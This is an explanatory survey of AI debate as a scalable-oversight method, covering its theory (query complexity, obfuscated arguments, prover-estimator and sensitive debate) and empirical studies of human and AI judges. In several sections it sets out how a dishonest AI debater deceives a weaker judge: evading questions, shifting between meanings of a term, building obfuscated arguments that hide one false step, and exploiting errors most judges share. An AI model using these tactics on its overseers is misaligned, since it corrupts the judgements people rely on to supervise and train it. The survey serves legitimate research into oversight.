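Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted program can prove the answer to any problem in PSPACE to a polynomial-time verifier by answering a series of questions. This method works without a second debater, but it requires an exact mathematical description of the whole task, and nobody has one for human judgement. When part of the task is a black box that the verifier can only put questions to, the result does not hold in general. The 2018 debate theorem still holds, which is a large part of the mathematical case for having two debaters.

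Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, would still prefer to do without the second AI model. They object that debate relies on two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that these conditions may not hold in practice. The objection about ability applies less to doubly-efficient debate, where the liar may have unlimited computing power, although the honest side must still be able to do the task. The objection about truthfulness is harder to answer, because the theorems describe what happens when one side follows the honest strategy but don't ensure that a model will follow it.

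Their alternative is for tasks whose result would stay the same if a small share of the human answers were wrong. Suppose a task uses 100,000 human judgements and can tolerate errors in 1% of them. To change the result, the AI system would have to falsify more than 1,000 judgements. A judge who checks 300 of the 100,000 at random would miss all the false ones only about 5% of the time. The full method also makes the system commit to its record of the judgements before it learns which ones the judge will check.

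Spot checks fail when the result depends on every answer, because one false entry among 100,000 can change the result and the judge will almost certainly miss it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method can handle every task of this kind. Debate can handle them all, at least when each question has a fixed answer, because Bob can point to the false entry.

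### How much of the debate the judge has to read

Even if the judge asks people about only one step, reading a long debate to find that step would take time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (binary digits) that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly.

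A computation can be described as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, gives the number of a gate whose output he says is wrong. If the circuit has a million gates, that number takes 20 bits to write. The judge reads those 20 bits, then the gate's two inputs and its output, for a total of 23. For a circuit with s gates, the judge has to read at most log(s) + 3 bits.

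The main theorem applies the same trick to the judge's own reasoning. In a debate that a polynomial-time judge could decide by reading all of it, Alice adds a record of every step that judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in the record. A new judge then has to check only one step of the old judge's work. So for any problem that debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge, a judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

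According to the paper, a judge would need "only around 20 queries" to settle a question a million bits long, however complex the problem is. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on all of its bits. But the proved maximum depends on how complicated the original judge's procedure is. If that procedure needed a trillion gates, the judge in the debate would still read at most 43 bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would hardly help, because it would still need at least 17 bits to be right two-thirds of the time.

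These figures don't translate directly into human reading time, because people read sentences and most of the 23 bits in the first example are the address of the disputed gate. In human terms, the judge looks up one line and checks it against the two lines it depends on, while Alice has to write out the entire computation. The debaters in this paper again have unlimited computing power, and the researchers list as an open problem whether the judge would still need so few bits without it.

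### What the theorems assume about people

In the prime-counting debate, 15 is not prime whatever the judge thinks, but the correct answer in the caffeine debate is defined as the share of people who would see a flaw in the study. If 75% of people would wrongly find a flaw in a sound study, an honest Alice should predict 75%. The theorem shows that a debate can reproduce the result of a very long process of human checking, but not that this process would have reached the truth.

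Treating people's answers as random accounts for disagreement among them, but not for mistakes that most of them share. The slides for the paper list this problem under future work, with the note that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong. The verdict depends on one step, so an error there isn't offset by the millions of steps that people would have judged correctly.

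Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict very accurately how people would answer any question. They acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems' abilities, and ask whether less accurate predictions would be enough.

Another assumption is that the judge can understand the disputed step on its own. A gate in a circuit depends on two other bits, and the judge can look at both. A clause in a contract may depend on a definition 40 pages earlier, on three other clauses and on how courts have read similar wording. If the judge needs all of that to assess the clause, the disputed question is no longer short, and the debate saves the judge much less work.

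The theorems also don't show that real debates behave like the mathematical ones. The 2026 paper still listed as an open question whether debates between actual language models need as few checks as the theory predicts.

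## False arguments whose error neither side can find

In the debate about the primes up to 16, Bob exposed a false count because he always knew which half of the range to dispute. If he knows that Alice is wrong but can't tell where, he has to guess, and he may end up disputing a true statement. OpenAI researchers ran into this problem in 2019 when they tested debate with people. It is still the strongest theoretical objection to the method, and a proposed safety case for debate depends on overcoming it.

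### Debates about physics

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people who understood physics, judged by people who didn't. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because the meltwater fills exactly the space the ice took up below the surface.) One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

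Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge questions, pretend not to understand them, or steer the discussion away from weak points. The team stopped making statistical comparisons and began changing the rules whenever a trick succeeded, so their experiments are better evidence of how debates fail than of how often they fail.

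| What the dishonest debater does | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Evades questions about a weak point | Each round narrows to one claim and one objection to it, and the last round decides the debate |
| Makes true claims that mislead when taken together | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Keeps dragging the debate back to the same question | Choosing what to debate next costs a few points |
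| Says 99.99% when the honest figure is 98% | Scores depend on how accurate the probabilities are, not on who was nearer this time |

Deducting points from a debater for choosing a topic works because an honest debater who knows where the mistake is will win the points back by reaching it. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

Dealing with ambiguity required a more unusual rule. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't cause a spill, because the trapped air had been displacing water too. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the amount displaced doesn't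 increase. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was attacked, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the switch.

The team's answer was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater is now attacking. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling; if it answers "ice and air", the claim that displacement increases. If it gives different answers when asked several times, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so for human debates the team proposed questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

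### The trick that no rule fixed

Barnes once argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that the distances must be equal if no energy is lost, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing water has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

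Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated argument problem in December 2020. An argument is obfuscated when four things are true of it:

- Both debaters know that its conclusion is false.
- A small number of wrong steps make it invalid.
- It has too many steps for a simple search to be likely to find a wrong one.
- Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are.

They also give a recipe for making such an argument. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. The debater then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, because in formal logic "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is not, but nobody knows which. Each assertion can be split in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements,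 and only one of them is false. In a real debate, the dishonest debater would choose statements that sound like an honest expert's.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. But Barnes told Filan (2021), the host of AXRP, that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone could get good at producing them with practice.

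### A factor hidden in one range

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 90. So she splits her claim into four:

| Alice's claim | True? |
|---|---|
| No factor from 2 to 23 | Yes |
| No factor from 24 to 45 | Yes |
| No factor from 46 to 67 | Yes |
| No factor from 68 to 89 | No, because 8,051 = 83 × 97 |

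Bob can know that Alice is wrong without knowing that 83 is a factor of 8,051. For any odd prime p, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 leaves 2,274, which a computer can work out in about a dozen squarings, so 8,051 is not prime. But Bob can't tell from the remainder which range contains a factor. If he picks ranges at random until only one number is left, he will reach 83 in about one debate in 88.

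With a number this small, Bob would try all 88 possible divisors and then dispute the last range. The argument is not obfuscated, because he can feasibly find the error. RSA-2048, a published test number for code-breakers, has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. Bob can still show quickly that it isn't prime, but there are about 10^308 numbers up to its square root, and no known method finds the factor in a feasible time. If he could always tell which half of the range to dispute, he could factor the number in about a thousand steps.

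Barnes and Christiano don't think this lie would fool a judge. Bob's proof that the quick test is reliable is fairly short, so he could argue that Alice would have found a mistake in it if there were one. Barnes and Christiano expect trouble when the honest argument is also long and depends on every step. Alice can then say of Bob's argument what he said of hers, that it must contain an error although she can't find it. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater who trusts it and one who doesn't, and almost every step the judge checks is correct.

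### Two ways to get the wrong result

If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody has found an error, a false claim can win. Computer scientists call this a failure of soundness. The judge could instead reject every long argument that might contain a hidden error, but then some true claims can't be defended, which is a failure of completeness.

Rejecting too many arguments is the safer mistake, but it could make debate much less useful. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Part of their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. An AI system may have learned from far more cases than any expert, and it won't be able to reproduce most of them.

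Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this may be impractical because, if a model relies on a shortcut learned in training, the full justification might be as long as its training data. One option in the post is to let Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims she can. For example, Bob could multiply two primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor of the result. This works only if Bob can make up a question along with its answer and Alice can't tell it from the real ones. The post gives a counterexample from cryptography in which Bob can't feasibly make up such questions.

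### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed that Bob shouldn't have to find the error at all. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are off. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few parts.
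3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another.
4. A calculation shows what these new probabilities imply about the claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points and he loses them. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
5. Alice picks one part. It becomes the next claim, and the debate returns to step 2, with more points at stake.
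6. When a part is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true, and Bob's last probability is scored against that verdict.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime and splits the possible factors into four ranges, claiming that each contains no factor. Bob says the number is certainly not prime and exactly one range contains a factor, with all four equally likely. He therefore gives each of her four claims a 75% chance of being true. These figures fit his earlier answer, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks a range and says 75% is too low. If the judge could settle that range immediately, she would gain 0.25 points three times out of four and lose 0.75 one time in four, which averages zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows something about where the factor is that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

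### Arguments that one mistake can overturn

Honest Alice needs an argument that can survive a small error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a number ρ (rho), which is lower for sturdier arguments. If each part of the argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the overall answer changes must be at most ρ × ε, however the errors are arranged.

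| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies find that a drug works: 400 out of 600 | 100 of the 400 | 4 |
| Most papers support a claim: 50 out of 99 | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| A proof has 1,000 steps and needs all of them | 1 of the 1,000 | 1,000 |

The drug argument meets a requirement of, say, ρ = 10, and the other two fail it.

To see why the condition is needed, suppose the 1,000-step proof is correct and Bob is the liar. He claims to be certain that the proof contains one mistake, and gives each step a 0.1% chance of being it. Alice knows that every step is right, but whichever one she picks, Bob's probability is off by only 0.1 percentage points. An honest Bob would give the same figures for an obfuscated argument, so the scoring can't reward Alice in one case and penalise her in the other. The protocol excludes true claims of this kind to keep false ones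 from winning.

When Alice has a stable argument and can answer every question it raises, she can guarantee a minimum score by being honest, whatever Bob does. Whatever dishonest strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average score below that minimum and takes little more computation than she uses. The 2025 version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three of the co-authors found the mistake and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

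The guarantee against a lying Alice is only an average over many questions, so she may get away with a lie on some of them. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. The computation allowed for Bob also grows so quickly with the number of parts that 600 studies could not be handled in one round. Going from four parts to ten multiplies it by about 650,000.

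### How much of the problem this solves

In comments on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't solve the examples from the 2020 post. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggested that it was a significant advance for anyone who hadn't known that soundness was achievable. Barnes replied that a judge could always get soundness by ignoring suspicious arguments, and that the original difficulty was telling honest arguments from dishonest ones.

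Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already said their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. It is plausible that many do in medicine or history, where conclusions often rest on many pieces of evidence, and that few do in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check formal proofs of the mathematical claims and using their protocol for the rest. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, but nobody has tested this.

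Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes they have similar abilities, as two copies of the same model would. Bob may have no defence if Alice is the stronger debater.

### The best protocol of this kind

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler method. Alice splits her claim into parts and says whether each one is true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, meaning its ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, and they repeat the process until the judge can check what remains.

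In the drug example, Alice says that 400 of 600 studies support her. If there is really no majority, at least 100 of those 400 claims are false, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. If checking a study takes a second argument of the same kind, and checking that one takes a third, his chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. Running the debate 300 times would therefore catch the lie about 99% of the time, even though the full argument could have 216 million parts at the lowest level.

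Bob only needs to know how the answer depends on the parts, not which of them are false. The guarantee also covers each question separately rather than an average across questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so developers would have to keep retraining him as she changes.

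The new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask one question at a time. For the proof with 1,000 necessary steps, Bob and the judge would together have to check at least 980 steps to be right 99% of the time. Proofs that use an exact mathematical description of the task can escape this limit, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could adapt them to human judgement.

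Their protocol has Bob choose at random, as if he knew nothing about the subject, and they leave open whether his own knowledge could help. Barnes pointed out that debaters who understand mathematics can often tell quickly whether a proposed step is correct, and hoped for rules that could distinguish arguments whose flaws debaters would notice from those whose flaws they would miss.

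## How well judges find the truth in debates

Theory can show which debates an honest debater can win, but not whether a real judge will pick the right answer. To test that, researchers need questions that judges can't answer reliably on their own but whose answers someone else can check. In the simplest experiments, researchers tell people or AI models to argue for an answer and count how often the judge picks the right one. They don't train the debaters on the verdicts.

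### Sandwiching

Most of these experiments are versions of sandwiching, a test that the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model's knowledge falls between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who mark the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and discredited claims. They can't consult a doctor or the medical literature, and doctors check the advice only after the non-experts are satisfied with it.

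Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used an answer key instead of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story.

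| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, even though the model often made mistakes. But participants saw the right answer after each question, which would be impossible if the model knew more than every expert. The researchers also left out the best of the five participants on each task, because those two people beat the model without help. When participants' combined vote on an exam question was at maximum confidence, it was still wrong 19% of the time.

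### The usual comparison, and two ways to be a weaker judge

Bowman and colleagues' participants talked to one assistant that was trying to help. Debate experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the single adviser may be trying to mislead. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. They assigned the consultant the right answer to argue for half the time and a wrong one otherwise, to imitate a model whose raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

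The judge also has to be weaker than the debaters. The easiest way to arrange this is to hide information from the judge, for example by letting only the debaters read a story. The other way is to choose a less able judge, such as a small model that sees the same maths problem as the debaters but is worse at maths. A well-chosen quotation may settle the question for a judge who only lacks information, but seeing another line of a proof doesn't help a judge who can't follow it. Advanced AI would probably have both more information and more ability than people, but most of the early experiments tested only the difference in information.

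### Experiments with long stories

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 writers read QuALITY stories and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one, using up to three quotations from the story. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Quotations made the workers more accurate but arguments didn't, and workers did best with the quotations alone.

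The writers had not seen one another's arguments, so they could not point out flaws in them. Later that year, the same group added a round of counter-arguments and found that judges performed about the same whether or not they saw arguments (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

Michael and colleagues gave debate a better chance. They hid the story from the judge completely, recruited 12 members of New York University's debating team among their 19 participants, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. Debaters could reveal short passages, which the software certified as genuine. The judge ended by giving a probability for each answer, and scored

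log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

After three extra rounds, a judge who puts 90% probability on the right answer scores −0.30, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.47. A judge who stops at the start with 50% on each answer scores −1.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, and judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. A judge who answered 50% and stopped would have scored higher than the consultancy average.

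When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

The 84% result calls for some caution because the difference between debate and consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the team began collecting consultancies months after it began collecting debates, with a partly different group of people. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters might therefore raise accuracy, unless the extra skill helps the dishonest debater more.

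Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
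| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The study also varied how persuasive the advisers were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This matters because training models on judges' verdicts would push them to become more persuasive. But the study made advisers more persuasive by picking the best of 16 arguments, which is much weaker pressure than training.

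Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that Khan and colleagues' tests suggest judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Parrish and colleagues had found the same with human writers. If the benefit did come from the quotations, the debaters helped mainly by searching the story for passages that favoured their own side. Khan and colleagues accept that without certified quotations, a liar could invent a different story.

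### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of weakness in judges, missing information and lesser ability, on nine sets of questions. In some sets, the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In the others, which included maths, logic and science, nothing was hidden. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of different strength judged them.

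When judges could not see the text, all but the weakest were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or their own guess. But every judge was most accurate when it could read the text itself.

When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate still beat consultancy, but the comparison with a judge answering alone was mixed. GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate with a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

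Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11, the judge had made a logical mistake of its own, often failing to recognise that the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The judges had never trained on debates, and the researchers suspect that practice would help.

The researchers also tested an "open" version of consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it would choose itself. The judge mostly accepted that answer, right or wrong. In open debate, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected a few more right ones.

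Which judge is better depends on what the verdicts are for. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always agrees with it is right 84 times, while a judge who accepts 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones is right only about 79 times. But the second judge's verdicts are more useful for training, because they would favour right answers. The first judge's verdicts would reward right and wrong answers equally, so the model would learn nothing about accuracy from them.

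### Claims that people already have opinions about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges assessed 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject they had a stake in, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. GPT-4o played the advisers and cited real references. Judges could question the advisers over three rounds.

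| | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The study's headline figures compare debate with consultancy after the session. Debate had an advantage of 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant. Debate improved both groups by about 7 points. The advantage was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse.

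Consultancy did the most damage when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. About half of those judges switched. Among mainstream judges overall, 22.9% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. Having an opponent therefore helped partly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers.

The researchers also used GPT-4o as a judge. It was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people, and 78.5% of the time when they told it to answer as a person with a particular background and beliefs and told the debaters about that person. However, the debaters were also GPT-4o, so these results are little evidence of how well a weak judge could supervise a stronger system.

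### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues offer the clearest explanation so far of when debate helps a weaker judge. They tested proposer-critic debate on programming problems and grid-pattern puzzles. The proposer and critic were copies of one model, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the proposed answer was correct. In the comparison, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

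The researchers used macro-F1, which scores a judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two, because accuracy would have been misleading. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves every answer is 70% accurate and has caught no mistakes, but gets a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked the answer itself, consultancy → debate |
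|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

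The last column covers a sample of verdicts that turned out to be correct.

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Those judges also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

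The gain came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Gemini 3 Flash could solve 12.5% of the grid puzzles alone, compared with 62.5% for the model it judged, so debate can help a judge that can rarely do the task itself.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Without the rebuttals, the three judges that had benefited gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For labelling answers, one critique may therefore work as well as a full debate and take less computation.

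Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In each pair, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were also either both present or both missing, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The size of the gain also depended on how the instructions were worded. With simpler instructions, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with answers a computer could grade, and they don't claim that the result applies to tasks such as designing an experiment.

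### People who changed their minds

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. On supersonic aircraft, for example, a judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject.

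Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, which matches an increase from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These figures come from only part of the study, which has 507 human judgements across five experiments.

The group whose accuracy rose by 16 points started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its rise may reflect an unlucky start. Two other groups read debates before going on to a discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither rise was statistically significant. The average rise across the three groups is about 10 points, which is probably a better guide than the first group's 16.

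AI judges gave mixed results when the researchers didn't assign them any beliefs:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. The paper's title is accurate about gains, but after the debate all of these judges except Gemma were still far more accurate than people. They probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate could add little and the dishonest debater could undermine what they knew.

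To create judges that were wrong at the start, the researchers told some models to hold a false belief and answer from that point of view, but to revise it if they had a good enough reason. Among these judges, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that stuck to the false belief may have been following the instruction to answer from it, rather than failing to understand the debate.

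The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no expert in the subjects checked them. The task also tested mostly factual knowledge, so it doesn't show whether people could follow a debate about a long piece of reasoning.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a group would judge better than one person. After a debate, they combined people's answers by vote, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people discussed the debate instead, the discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

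Individual judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. Among people who read debates, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Khan and colleagues had found a similar pattern with hidden stories. Dropping verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. A developer could discard uncertain verdicts, but the remaining questions might be mostly easy ones.

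Panels of AI judges did worse. The researchers built panels of three or seven judges in which those with a true belief outnumbered those with a false one by one, or the reverse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the majority. When consensus was not required, minority judges who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong (25.8% against 17.7%).

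Panels of seven judges built from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy during discussion. The judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Seven judges were no more accurate than three under any method, and adding judges will not correct a mistake they all share.

### The results side by side

| Study | Judge | Judge's weakness | Alone or before | Consultancy | Debate |
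|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, April 2022 | People | Too little time to read a story | – | – | No gain from arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | People | Hard story questions | – | – | No gain from arguments |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Hidden story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Hidden story | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
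| Khan and colleagues | People | Hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | Hidden story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | AI | Hidden text | – | Worse than debate for most judges | Better than alone for three of four judges |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | AI | Less ability | – | Worse than debate | Mixed compared with alone |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Strong prior beliefs | 61–63% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
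| Elasky and colleagues | AI | Less ability | – | Baseline | 7–16 points better in three pairs of five |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Unfamiliar subjects | 41.3% (debate), 51.3% (consultancy) | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Weaker than the debaters | 84–85% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

### Whether consultancy is too easy to beat

Judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy in most rows of this table, but Kenton and colleagues say consultancy is likely a weak baseline, since half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer. In their view, the evidence for debate would be stronger if judges using it clearly outperformed judges answering alone, or even matched judges who can read the hidden text.

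The COVID-19 study shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points overall but raised judges' accuracy by only 7 points over their own first answers. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate and consultancy both reduced accuracy, so a win over consultancy would have been little evidence that debate helps.

A consultant that chooses its own answer is a fairer comparison for debate, because it is closer to how people use AI models now. Elasky and colleagues made this comparison and still found gains from debate in three pairs. On the programming tasks, they also tried adding a second consultant to match the extra computation that debate uses, but the pair that had benefited from debate still did better with it.

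In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants who argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. If each consultant speaks once, the judge sees the same format as in a one-turn debate. Before any training, judges were equally accurate with double consultancy and debate. Debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy may therefore come largely from hearing both sides, whether or not they respond to each other.

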